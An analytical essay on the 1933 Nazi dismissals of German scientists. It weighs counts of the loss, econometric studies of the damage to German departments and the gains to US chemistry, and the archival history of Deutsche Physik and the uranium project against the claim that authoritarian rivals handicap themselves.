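# The 1933 Nazi purge of German science as evidence that authoritarian rivals handicap themselves

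## The 1933 dismissals and the argument built on them

In April 1933, a little over two months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the German government began removing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from its universities. Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics, and the mathematician Richard Courant both lost their chairs at Göttingen. The purge reached Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938. German science led the world at the time. Its universities employed 27 percent of the physicists and 42 percent of the chemists who won Nobel Prizes from 1910 to 1940, according to Waldinger (2008) in *Peer Effects in Science*. Many of the dismissed scholars found work in Britain and the United States, and several later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

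That sequence has made the purge a stock example for the argument that authoritarian states tend to damage their own science through repression and so lose ground to freer rivals. People now apply this self-handicap argument to China and to the race to build advanced AI. How well the German case supports it depends first on what the government did and to whom.

### The civil service law

The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service of 7 April 1933 provided the legal basis for the dismissals. Most German professors were civil servants, so the law applied to them directly, and an order of 6 May extended it to the rest of the teaching staff. The law allowed dismissals "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law" (translation from German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*).

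Paragraph 3 forced civil servants "of non-Aryan descent" into retirement, and a decree four days later made one Jewish grandparent enough to qualify. It therefore covered baptised Christians who had never thought of themselves as Jewish. Paragraph 4 allowed the dismissal of anyone whose past political activity gave no guarantee of loyalty to the "national state". *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (2007), by the historians Grüttner and Kinas, explains that its main targets in the universities were members of the Social Democratic, liberal and Catholic Centre parties. Paragraph 6 let ministries retire people merely to simplify the administration, and became a convenient pretext for removing scholars when the political evidence was too thin for paragraph 4 or an exemption protected them from paragraph 3. People removed under any of these paragraphs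 had no right of appeal.

President Paul von Hindenburg, the commander-in-chief of the First World War, insisted on the exemptions. They covered officials in post since August 1914, veterans who had fought at the front, and those who had lost a father or son in the war. The exemptions ended on 31 December 1935, though accounts differ. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* says the government revoked them after Hindenburg's death in August 1934, which suggests they ended that year. But on 14 November 1935 the government issued the first regulation under the Reich Citizenship Law, one of the Nuremberg Laws. Its fourth paragraph, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *The Reich Citizenship Law of September 15, 1935*, retired all Jewish civil servants as of 31 December 1935. It also set special pension terms for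 front-line veterans, which would have been unnecessary if the veterans had already gone. In a cable to Washington at the time, *The Ambassador in Germany (Dodd) to the Secretary of State*, Dodd (1935) also reported that Jewish officials would go at the end of the year and that former front fighters would still draw pay.

Even then, a few people escaped dismissal because the 1935 regulation defined a Jew more narrowly than the 1933 decree had, usually as someone with at least three Jewish grandparents. Further decrees in 1937 targeted scholars with two Jewish grandparents or with Jewish spouses. Grüttner and Kinas estimate that by the outbreak of war, about four dozen university teachers remained whom the regime objected to on racial grounds.

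Some scientists left while they could still have stayed. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics at Göttingen, was exempt as a veteran but resigned in protest at the dismissal of his colleagues. The chemist Fritz Haber, another laureate, also left, as did Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician in Berlin. Waldinger counts such people among the dismissed, reasoning that nearly all of them would have lost their posts in 1935 anyway. That seems right for measuring what Germany lost, though the totals therefore include some people who chose when to leave.

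### How many scholars lost their posts

Published figures for the loss range from under 15 percent to 39 percent of academic staff, mostly because the studies cover different groups of people and different years.

The American sociologist Edward Hartshorne made the earliest careful count, in 1937. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) gives his result as 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15 percent of 7,266 researchers at universities and technical universities. The dates look wrong, because the dismissals in Hartshorne's own tables, which Grüttner and Kinas reprint with corrections, run to April 1936. Those tables include 1,097 dismissals at universities and technical universities, close enough to 1,111 that the two figures almost certainly cover the same three years. Adding commercial colleges and other institutions brings the total to 1,145 out of 7,979, or 14.3 percent. Hartshorne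 worked from university calendars and the files of a British refugee organisation, yet his total has held up well. Kinas checked the archives of four universities and found 385 dismissals for the same period, compared with Hartshorne's 386, although errors at Halle and Greifswald happened to cancel out.

Hartshorne published too early to count the later dismissals. Grüttner and Kinas tracked everyone who was teaching at 15 universities in the winter of 1932–33, including retired professors, until 1945. They found that 901 of 4,358 (20.7 percent) had lost their posts. They estimated the national figure at 18.6 percent, because most of the eight universities they had not yet covered had lost a smaller share of their staff. Including the few who resigned on political grounds without being under threat themselves raises the estimate to 19.3 percent. Grüttner has since completed the count for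 all 23 universities. The resulting database, *Vertreibungen aus den deutschen Universitäten im Nationalsozialismus* (De Gruyter Brill, 2024), holds 1,300 names, which suggests the estimate was a little low, unless the database uses a wider definition.

The 39 percent figure comes from Christian von Ferber, a German scholar who in 1956 compared the teaching staff of 1931 with that of 1938 and called the difference an "emigration loss". The difference included everyone who had died, retired or changed jobs in the meantime. Historians repeated the figure for decades.

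Waldinger has the best figures for the sciences. He listed every physicist, chemist and mathematician with the right to lecture at a German university and found that the purge removed 13.6 percent of the physicists, 13.1 percent of the chemists and 18.3 percent of the mathematicians in 1933 and 1934. When he later extended the count to 1940, the shares rose only slightly, to 15.0 percent of physicists (51 people), 14.1 percent of chemists and 18.7 percent of mathematicians. The historian Klaus Fischer had independently arrived at 15.5 percent of physicists for the same years.

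Older histories give a much higher share. Alan Beyerchen's *Scientists under Hitler* (1977), long the standard work on the physicists, reports that at least 25 percent of the academic physicists of 1933 lost their positions during the Nazi period, according to a summary by its publisher, Open Road Media. The longer period cannot explain much of the gap, since Fischer and Waldinger both counted to 1940 and found losses of about 15 percent. A difference in the ranks counted is a likelier cause. "Academic physicists" can include assistants who worked in university institutes without the right to lecture, and Waldinger leaves them out. The dismissed physicists were about five years younger than those who stayed, and full professors had a lower loss rate (about 11 percent) than the rest, so a count that included more junior physicists would probably find a heavier loss. Ute Deichmann, a historian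 of chemistry and biology in the Nazi period, told the Minnesota Daily that between 16 and 25 percent of physicists emigrated, which roughly spans the two estimates.

The figures also depend on which universities are counted. Deichmann's figure for chemists is about 24 percent, far above Waldinger's. Her survey includes Austrian universities, and Vienna lost 45 percent of its teaching staff after 1938. Waldinger's sample also has five more universities than hers, all with few dismissals. Both figures are correct, but comparing Deichmann's figure for chemists with Waldinger's for physicists makes it seem that chemistry suffered more, when by Waldinger's count the two fields lost nearly the same share.

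Most of the victims lost their posts on racial grounds. Of the 901 cases that Grüttner and Kinas examined, 645 were Jewish or "non-Aryan" and another 79 had a spouse who was. The remaining fifth were socialists, liberals, some conservatives, theologians caught up in the regime's struggle with the churches, and homosexuals.

### Where the loss fell

Losses at individual universities varied widely around the national average. Frankfurt and Berlin each lost more than a third of their teachers, while Tübingen lost 8 out of 200. The main reason is that some universities had been willing to appoint Jewish scholars before 1933 and others had not, so those that lost the fewest teachers were often those that had kept Jews out.

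Losses varied even more between individual departments. Göttingen, then among the world's leading centres for physics and mathematics, lost 8 of its 20 physicists and 10 of its 16 (17 in one of Waldinger's papers) mathematicians, but none of its chemists. In mathematics, Göttingen and the University of Berlin together accounted for 15 of the 41 dismissals that Waldinger found for 1933 and 1934, while 15 of the country's 33 departments lost nobody. At a banquet in 1934, the Nazi education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was faring there now that it was free of Jewish influence, and Hilbert replied that there was really none any more.

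The dismissed were also better than average, at least by their publication records. Waldinger's later figures show that the dismissed physicists, 15 percent of their field, had written 23.8 percent of its papers in the top journals and received 64 percent of its citations. The citation figure runs up to the present day, so it includes recognition that some of their papers gained decades after 1933, in part while the physicists were building careers abroad. Waldinger's 2008 paper counts only the first fifty years after publication, which puts their share of citations at about 39 percent. The two datasets differ somewhat in whom they include, but the share of papers is similar in both (about 20 percent in the earlier one), so the longer citation period probably explains most of the difference. Even the fifty-year count runs into the 1970s and beyond. The share of papers is therefore a safer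 guide to what a well-informed observer could have seen leaving in 1933, and it puts the dismissed physicists' output at roughly one and a half times that of the average physicist.

The pattern was similar in mathematics, where the 18.3 percent of professors who were dismissed accounted for 31 percent of the papers and 47 percent of the citations. The dismissed chemists were closer to their field's average. Losing colleagues did not always lower a department's average citation record. Cologne's rose after it lost two of its six mathematicians, because those two had been cited less than the rest.

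### Where the dismissed went

Many of the dismissed fled first to neighbouring European countries, where they often found only temporary posts, and the German conquests of the early war years forced many of them to move again. The physicists, chemists and mathematicians went mainly to the United States, which eventually took the largest group, and to Britain, Turkey and Palestine. William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, set up the Academic Assistance Council in spring 1933 to find them positions. An American counterpart, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Scholars, followed the same year. The dismissed also formed their own association, which in 1936, with help from the Rockefeller Foundation, published a list of about 1,650 displaced scholars for foreign universities to hire from. Famous scientists seldom needed such help, but older and less known ones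 did and had a harder time.

Of the 901 scholars in all subjects whom Grüttner and Kinas traced, 560 emigrated and 337, more than a third, remained in Germany. Nazi violence killed 38 of the 901, most of them because they were Jewish, and 36 took their own lives. Most of those who stayed survived but were shut out of their profession, so German universities lost them and no other country gained them. Waldinger writes that only a minority of the dismissed scientists stayed and that most of those died in the camps or by suicide, but this was not true of scholars across all subjects.

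### Five claims in one argument

The Linda Hall Library's *Law for the Restoration* (2026), a short essay by the historian of science William Ashworth, makes the self-handicap argument. Ashworth calls the law short-sighted and "a boon" to Hitler's "future enemies". He writes that Germany lost its best scientists and had too few competent atomic physicists left to mount its own Manhattan Project, while émigrés became mainstays of the American one. He adds that today's dictators could learn from the episode but will not. Ashworth says the law ended the careers of "thousands" of scientists at German universities, but counts of dismissed university teachers come to between 1,100 and 1,300 across all subjects, including law and theology. The larger problem is that this kind of argument combines several claims that need different evidence.

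1. The purge harmed German science. The counts establish who left. They do not establish how much research went undone as a result, since those who stayed might have made up some of the difference, and Waldinger's estimates of the damage address that separately. Nor were dismissals the only possible source of harm: the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were campaigning against modern physics itself as "Jewish".

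2. Germany's rivals gained. This does not follow from the German loss. A physicist might end up in an American laboratory, in Istanbul, or at home without work.

3. The loss and the gain affected a contest that mattered, which nearly always means the race for the atomic bomb. The presence of émigrés in the Manhattan Project is half of the case at most. The other half is a judgement about what Germany would have done had they stayed.

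4. Harm of this sort is typical of authoritarian states. A single country cannot show that, and Germany is an awkward one to generalise from, because four-fifths of the dismissals followed from a racial doctrine that most dictatorships do not share.

5. The lesson carries over to China and AI. For that, the Chinese government would have to be driving away, or silencing, the people on whom its AI research depends, on a scale large enough to change its position against the United States.

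## Statistical studies of Germany's loss and America's gain

Judging the damage requires estimating what German science and its rivals would have achieved without the purge. The economist Fabian Waldinger and his co-authors have done most of the statistical work on this question.

It is hard to measure how much eminent professors contribute to a department's success, because their departments also tend to have better students and laboratories. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, outside events that change some groups and not others. The purge comes close to one because the government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, whatever the quality of their research, and removed most of them within months. The losses varied widely between departments, so those that escaped them give an idea of how the others might have fared without the purge.

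Waldinger's basic method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If departments with dismissals published ten fewer papers a year after 1933 and departments without them published four fewer, the estimated effect of the dismissals is a loss of six papers a year. The estimate is right only if output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the dismissals.

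The method also excludes any harm that fell on all departments equally. Student numbers dropped throughout the 1930s, for example, partly because of Nazi quotas but also because of the Depression and the small birth cohorts of the First World War. Excluding such common changes helps isolate the effect of the dismissals, but it means the estimates don't measure the total harm Nazi rule did to German science.

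### Students and colleagues

In his 2010 article, Waldinger followed all 690 students who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each of the 33 departments by how often other researchers cited its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932, and used the dismissals to isolate changes in department quality that were unrelated to which students chose which department.

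Students did worse where the quality of their department fell. A drop of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely quality varied between departments, lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. These are large effects, since only 24 percent of all students published in a top journal and 19 percent became full professors. The same drop reduced a student's lifetime citations by 6.3, against an average of 11.

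The departures of Jewish students do not explain the result. Only about four a year had been finishing mathematics doctorates, and excluding them did not change the estimates.

The damage was concentrated in a few places. Among the 18 departments that lost at least one mathematician, average quality fell in seven and rose in ten, including Cologne, according to Waldinger's figures. But the seven included Göttingen and Berlin, where the best students from elsewhere had gone to finish their training.

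Germany had a limited number of professorships, so when a Göttingen student missed one, somebody else presumably got it. The 10-point effect therefore shows who suffered from the loss of good teachers better than it shows how many capable mathematicians the country went without. The citations are better evidence of a loss to the country, because one student can gain citations without another losing any.

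The professors who stayed seem to have been unaffected, at least in how much they published. In the 2012 version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger tracked every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared those who lost eminent colleagues with those who lost none, to test whether scientists' output depended on the people they worked near. He found no such effect, even where the lost colleagues were of very high quality.

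This finding counts against the simplest version of the self-handicap argument, in which the purge crippled the scientists who remained. Colleagues may still have mattered, because a physicist in Göttingen could draw on work done in Berlin or Leipzig, and the country's loss of a leading figure would have affected scientists at every university. But the finding suggests that any lasting damage to the affected departments did not come from reduced output by the scientists who stayed.

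### Departments up to 1980

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016), the longest of the studies, covers 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics from 1926 to 1980. It compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings. Both hit some departments hard and spared others, so the comparison gives a rough idea of whether science depends more on people or on facilities.

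Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its buildings. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after the first loss and the 48th after the second. If the effect grows in proportion to the loss, output at Göttingen's physics department, which lost 40 percent of its staff, would have fallen by about 0.8 standard deviations.

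The two losses differed even more in how long they lasted. The effect of the bombing faded after the war, but the departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, by which time nearly all of those dismissed would have retired or died anyway.

The damage lasted because of how departments hire. Successful scientists want to work alongside other successful scientists, so a department that lost its best people made weaker appointments, which made the next round of hiring harder. This is why losing top scientists did much more damage than losing ordinary ones. This explanation also fits the finding that the remaining colleagues published as much as before, since the departments declined by failing to attract strong scientists.

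The dismissed scientists were better than average, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect. A government that removed a random tenth of its scientists would probably do less harm per scientist lost than the purge did.

Working versions of the paper also estimate Germany's total loss at 9,576 papers in top journals, about eight times the 1,181 that the dismissed scientists wrote themselves. The estimate counts the rest as papers that better successors would have written over the following decades. This figure is the most striking in the literature, but it also requires the most assumptions.

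### Testing the German estimates

The main problem with the total is that the study compares departments with one another. If the purge led a gifted young physicist to choose Munich over Göttingen, Göttingen would have one physicist fewer and Munich one more, so the gap between them would widen by two even though Germany had lost nobody. If much of the decline in hiring came from such choices, adding up the affected departments' losses overstates the country's loss.

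A national total therefore also requires assuming that the purge had little effect on the other German departments. Waldinger uses Swiss departments as a second comparison group, which helps because they were outside the German system and did not gain when a scientist chose Munich over Göttingen. They are not a perfect control, because Switzerland escaped the war and its universities could hire German-speaking refugees.

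Part of the measured decline may also reflect mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high values to fall back towards the average. The purge hit some of the most successful departments hardest, and top-ranked departments tend to slip even without a purge. When Waldinger controls for this, the effect of losing a tenth of the staff shrinks from 0.2 standard deviations to between 0.10 and 0.15. If the national total shrank in proportion, it would be roughly 5,000 to 7,000 papers. That is still at least four times what the dismissed scientists wrote, so the conclusion that the damage went well beyond their own work still holds, although the displacement problem also applies to the smaller total.

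The results for physics alone are weaker. Most of the estimates that weight papers by citations are not statistically significant, meaning they could plausibly be due to chance. With only 51 dismissed physicists, even a real effect would be hard to detect. People who cite the purge usually have physics in mind, but the statistical evidence for a lasting loss of influential work comes mainly from pooling physics with chemistry and mathematics.

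A study that runs to 1980 also has to separate the effects of the purge from those of everything else that happened to German universities, including the division of the country. Partition was disruptive enough that *A natural experiment reveals the impact of geopolitical shocks on the trajectory* (Zhou, Akbaritabar and colleagues, 2026) treats it and reunification as a separate natural experiment. The short-run estimates are less affected by this problem, since most of the dismissals came six years before the war.

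Waldinger warns against applying the comparison of people and buildings to the present without adjustment, because research now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, than it did in the 1930s. A mathematician in 1935 needed little more than a library. In a field where leading work requires a very costly machine, losing the machine might do far more harm than the bombing of a university institute did, and owning one might help a country attract replacements for the people it had driven away.

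### American patents in the émigrés' fields

None of this shows that anyone else benefited. The best quantitative evidence of a benefit is in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, where Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the fields of émigré chemists. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. Émigré physicists, including those on the atomic bomb project, often did classified work that never appeared in a patent.

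*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, December 2013 draft) starts from all 535 academic chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 of whom lost their posts between 1933 and 1941. Of those dismissed, 26 became professionally active in the United States and another 26 in Britain. The American patent office sorts inventions into classes by technology. The paper compares the 60 classes that contained at least one patent by an émigré to the United States with 106 that contained patents by other German chemists but none by the émigrés.

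The outcome is the number of patents that American inventors received in each class each year from 1920 to 1970. It excludes the émigrés' own patents, so it measures their effect on other inventors.

| Patent classes | Average patents per class a year, before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 without émigré patents | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |
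| Difference between the changes | | | 107.8 |

American patenting nearly doubled in the émigrés' classes and grew by about a seventh in the others, an unadjusted difference in growth of about 108 patents per class a year. A regression that controls for permanent differences between classes and for changes common to all of them estimates the difference at 105.2.

Moser and colleagues then account for other possible explanations one at a time. A scientific breakthrough might have increased patenting in a field everywhere, so they control for American patents granted to inventors from countries that received no dismissed chemists, and the estimate falls to 91.7. Younger technologies may grow faster, and controlling for the age of each class lowers it to 84.8. In some classes competing firms had agreed to pool their patents, which can discourage invention, and controlling for that reduces it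 to 75.4.

The 31 percent is 75.4 patents divided by 240.9, the average number of patents per class per year in the comparison group. The same 75.4 patents would be an increase of about 50 percent over the émigré classes' own average before 1933.

The increase was larger where the émigrés were more active. Classes with a single émigré patent, which make up 24 of the 60, gained about 17 patents a year, too few to distinguish from chance. Those with two gained 95, and those with three or more gained 130. This pattern would appear if the émigrés caused the increase, but also if more of them had gone into fields that were already about to grow.

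### Did the émigrés choose growing fields?

A patent class counted as an émigré class if an émigré patented in it at any time up to 1970. If an émigré moved into a branch of chemistry that was already booming, the boom would therefore look like the result of immigration. The United States might also have attracted the most productive of the dismissed scientists, in which case the estimated effect would overstate what a typical refugee contributed.

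Historical evidence suggests that selection often worked in the other direction. Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent refugees. Arnold Weissberger, who patented photographic chemistry for Kodak in Rochester, went to America only after failing to find a university post in Britain. Antisemitism kept others out of promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists more readily than organic chemists, and may have been more open to émigrés in fields where American invention was weak.

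To deal with selection, Moser and colleagues use an instrumental variable, a factor that influenced which fields the émigrés worked in but should have no other connection with later American patenting. Their instrument is whether any dismissed chemist, regardless of where they later went, had patented in a class before 1933. Chemists in Weimar Germany were unlikely to have chosen their research topics by guessing which fields would grow in America after a Nazi takeover.

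Classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 were 33.9 percentage points more likely than others to become émigré classes. American inventors produced 57.8 more patents a year in those classes after 1933. If the émigrés account for all of that increase, dividing 57.8 by 0.339 gives the estimated effect of an émigré class, which is about 170 patents a year, or 71 percent of the comparison group's average.

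Moser and colleagues conclude that the simpler estimate of 31 percent is, if anything, too low. But the 71 percent is not a good estimate of the effect across all 60 classes. Patenting in the average émigré class rose by 138 patents a year in total. An effect of 170 would mean that, without the émigrés, patenting there would have fallen by about 32 a year while it was rising in the comparison classes. The estimate applies only to classes that the émigrés entered because dismissed chemists had worked there before, and the effect may well have been larger than average in those classes.

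In the main estimates, the two groups of classes show almost no difference in growth before 1933, which supports comparing them. But when Moser and colleagues allow each class to continue along its own earlier trend, many of the estimates for individual years are no longer statistically significant, although the years taken together still show an effect. The same adjustment lowers the estimates based on the dismissed chemists' old fields, and the researchers concede in their draft that the main estimates may overstate the effect of immigration.

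An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year. The number of separate inventions would be smaller, because one patent can count in several classes, but it is still a lot to credit to 26 professors, only 13 of whom held American patents themselves. More likely, the professors worked in fields that a much larger group of émigrés also entered. The more than 133,000 German Jewish refugees who had reached the United States by 1944 included about 2,400 academics, and Moser and colleagues found that younger chemists who had not yet become professors in Germany patented in the same fields. This makes the result more believable as an effect of the whole exodus, but less useful for estimating how much one eminent scientist contributed.

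### Newcomers, incumbents and the delay

The gain came mainly from people who entered the émigrés' fields after 1933. Moser and colleagues traced the patent histories of nearly a million inventors and found that those already working in these fields did not become more productive. Most of the entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so the émigrés do not seem to have just drawn inventors away from other branches of chemistry. People who had shared a patent with an émigré became especially active after 1940, and their own collaborators were also more productive in these fields into the 1960s.

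German departments declined because they could no longer attract good people, while American chemistry grew because the émigrés' fields drew new people in. Scientists already working in the two countries stayed about as productive as before.

The annual estimates peak in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or more after the first dismissals. A small part of the delay is administrative, since the German and Austrian chemists' patents were granted an average of 3.3 years after application. Most of it probably reflects how long the refugees took to find posts and to attract and train others. The evidence from chemistry therefore supports the claim that a rival gained, but most of the measured gain came too late to affect the war.

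The Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed had a less welcome effect on the Americans already in the field. According to Moser and colleagues, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians published less in the fields where the newcomers were active, possibly because both groups were competing for journal space and other resources that could not expand quickly.

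The two results can be reconciled. Borjas and Doran focused on incumbents, and the incumbents in American chemistry did not gain either. The study of chemists also counted everyone who entered the field later, and the number of patents is not fixed, whereas journals have limited pages. A country may therefore gain more from another's refugees if it has room for more scientists. In the 1930s the United States often lacked that room. University posts were scarce during the Depression, and many refugees struggled to get visas.

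## Archival history: Deutsche Physik and the German uranium project

Because the statistical studies reveal little about wartime physics, historians have had to reconstruct it from letters, personnel files and some 400 secret research reports that the Allies collected at the end of the war. These records provide evidence on whether Nazi ideology damaged the physics that remained in Germany and whether the purge kept Hitler from getting an atomic bomb.

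### Lenard, Stark and "Jewish" physics

Philipp Lenard won the Nobel Prize in 1905 for his work on cathode rays, which are streams of electrons. Johannes Stark won it in 1919 for discovering how electric fields change the light that atoms emit. According to *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, by the science writer Philip Ball, both were experimenters who could not follow the mathematics of the new theoretical physics, and both thought Einstein had stolen their ideas. Lenard criticised relativity as early as 1910, but his attacks became openly racial only in the 1920s.

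Their movement, Deutsche Physik ("German physics"), taught that race determines how people do science. Stark wrote in 1934 that Germans observe nature as it is, while Jews spin theories cut off from experience and court the press. Lenard (1936, *Excerpt from German Physics*) complained of an "all-corrupting foreign spirit permeating physics and mathematics" in the introduction to his textbook, also titled *Deutsche Physik*. In practice, the movement applied the label "Jewish" to many people who were not Jews. Stark blamed his failure to get a professorship on a "Jewish and pro-Semitic circle" around two non-Jews, Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, and Arnold Sommerfeld, the leading theorist in Munich.

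Lenard and Stark had praised Hitler in print in 1924, and after 1933 his government rewarded them. Lenard, who had already retired, received mostly honours. Stark became president of the Reich Physical-Technical Institute, the national standards laboratory, and of the German Research Foundation, the main source of grants. He also wanted control of university appointments, the physics journals and the German Physical Society.

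Stark failed almost at once to win the presidency of the German Physical Society. *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (Hoffmann and Walker, 2004) describes the Society's meeting at Würzburg in September 1933, where Stark announced that his institute would become the central authority for German physics. Max von Laue, another Nobel laureate, had spoken before him and compared the campaign against Einstein to the Church's persecution of Galileo. The Society chose an industrial physicist as president instead. Laue later kept Stark out of the Prussian Academy of Sciences as well, and the regime did not punish him for either act. Stark lost control of the research foundation in 1936 and of the institute in 1939.

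The historian Mark Walker, in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context*, finds no Nazi plan to remake science, though contemporaries took Stark's rise as proof of one. Most Nazi leaders did not think science important enough to bother with. Stark was one of many party men trying to build a private empire, and he made too many enemies among the others. The main journals kept publishing work on relativity and citing Einstein, while the followers of Deutsche Physik had to publish their polemics in their own journal.

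### The attack on Heisenberg

The movement did most damage in Munich. Sommerfeld was due to retire and wanted Werner Heisenberg, a co-founder of quantum mechanics, to succeed him. In July 1937 Stark attacked Heisenberg in the SS weekly, *Das Schwarze Korps*. The paper called Heisenberg a "white Jew", by which it meant a non-Jew with a Jewish spirit. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who had him investigated for about a year.

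Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's foremost aerodynamicist, wrote to Himmler on 12 July 1938 to defend Heisenberg. He conceded that some "non-Aryan" researchers were inferior and called Einstein personally insufferable, but insisted that Einstein's physics was first class and that removing it would wreck what others had built on it. Himmler replied on 21 July with letters to Prandtl, Heisenberg and his own deputy, Reinhard Heydrich. *The rise of Nazism to the beginning of the war*, an online course page, quotes Himmler as saying "we cannot afford to lose this man or have him killed". His reason was that Heisenberg was young enough to train the next generation.

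Heisenberg still did not get the chair. In 1939 it went to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer whom Ball calls undistinguished. Müller took on a pupil of Stark's, Ludwig Glaser, whose racism was so extreme that the authorities later moved him to Poland and then Prague.

Munich was the movement's most important gain, and it made few others. At Karlsruhe, Lenard's former assistant Alfons Bühl took over the physics department in 1934 after the regime forced out his predecessor as politically unreliable. At Heidelberg, Lenard's allies made life so miserable for his successor, the experimenter Walther Bothe, that he left for a research institute in the same city. Walker describes the movement as a small clique whose successes were "very few" and did not last.

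### Why the regime chose useful physicists

Physicists who felt threatened by Stark looked for patrons, and from 1936, as Germany rearmed, they found them in the armed forces, industry and the party. Walker compares the Deutsche Physik movement to the SA, the Nazi storm troopers. Hitler had needed the SA to win power, but he turned on its leaders once their demands for a further revolution got in his way. Similarly, calls for an "Aryan" science had helped bring universities into line in 1933, but by the later 1930s the most powerful Nazis cared more about what physics could do for them.

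In return for this support, the physicists adopted some of their opponents' language. Walker's chapter *Compromising with Hitler* (2024) recounts that they wrote Einstein out of the history of relativity as part of their counterattack on Deutsche Physik. In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, the president of the Physical Society, sent the education ministry a memorandum warning that German physics had fallen behind American physics. He blamed low university budgets, the neglect of theory, appointments that ignored merit, and the fading appeal of an academic career. He was lobbying for money, so he had reason to exaggerate. He did not list the dismissals as a cause, and could hardly have done so in a document that endorsed "the justified struggle against the Jew Einstein".

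Two of Ramsauer's complaints, about theory and appointments, are consistent with the influence of Deutsche Physik. But the movement's direct effects were a few bad appointments to chairs and several years of wasted time for its opponents, and the regime had largely abandoned it by early in the war. The dismissals removed about 15 percent of physicists, and the regime never reversed them. Himmler's argument for keeping Heisenberg applied equally to Max Born, yet the government almost never applied it to people it classed as Jewish. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who lost his chair in Berlin and then did military research at Siemens, was a rare exception.

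Walker writes that competent and often quite good physicists were ready to fill the empty posts. This is compatible with Waldinger's finding that departments declined after the purge, because even a competent successor to Born was likely to be a weaker physicist.

### The uranium project

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Their longtime collaborator, the Austrian-born physicist Lise Meitner, had fled that summer because she was of Jewish descent. She and her nephew Otto Frisch, also an émigré, worked out the physics of the discovery from abroad.

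Within months several German scientists alerted the government to its uses. The Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army about nuclear explosives, and in September 1939 the Army Ordnance Office began a research project spread across several institutes. The government told Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, to take German citizenship if he wanted to run military research there. He refused and left for Cornell.

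An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, which requires a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. The Germans made little progress with separation and concentrated on a reactor.

The German uranium project used heavy water as its moderator, and historians long blamed this on a mistake by Bothe, whose measurements suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), Walker shows that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle had traced the problem to impurities in the graphite and told the army so. The army chose heavy water because pure graphite looked too expensive.

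In the winter of 1941–42 the army reviewed the project. A report of about 150 pages recommended an industrial effort to build reactors and produce bomb material. The army declined because the attack on the Soviet Union had stalled and Germany needed weapons sooner. The research continued on a laboratory scale under civilian control, and when the war ended Germany still had no working reactor.

### Goudsmit's lesson and Walker's reply

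Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born American physicist, led the scientific side of the Alsos Mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what the Germans had achieved. His parents had died at Auschwitz. In his book *Alsos* (1947) he argued that Nazi rule had ruined German science through complacency, political interference and hero worship, and that science under fascism could probably never equal science in a democracy.

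Goudsmit meant this as a warning to Americans. He thought they were complacent about the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, and he opposed those who wanted to keep nuclear research under wartime secrecy and military control. He used the German case to argue against government control of science, including in the United States.

His evidence contained serious errors. He claimed that the Germans thought of a bomb as a reactor running out of control and had not seriously considered plutonium. Walker found that by 1942 they knew, at least in principle, that a bomb would use fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 or in plutonium. Walker concluded that they were working towards nuclear weapons and had competent administrators. He attributed the lack of a German bomb to the army's decision, the shortage of resources and the course of the war. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024)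 keeps to this explanation, arguing that Germany did not need new weapons while it was winning quickly, and that it was too late to build them once the war slowed down.

The army's forecast was sound, since the Americans, with far greater resources, did not test a bomb until July 1945. Walker also refutes the story, which Heisenberg encouraged after the war, that German physicists held back on moral grounds. Because they knew nobody could finish a bomb in time, they had no need to obstruct one.

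In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German 'A-Bomb'* (1991), a letter to the magazine that had published Walker's article, Jonothan Logan defended Goudsmit, with whom he had once worked. He argued that an army committee's verdict could not explain so much, because Allied physicists had repeatedly persuaded cautious officials to change their minds. He thought the Germans had failed to do the same because they believed they were ahead, overestimated the difficulty and worked in rival groups.

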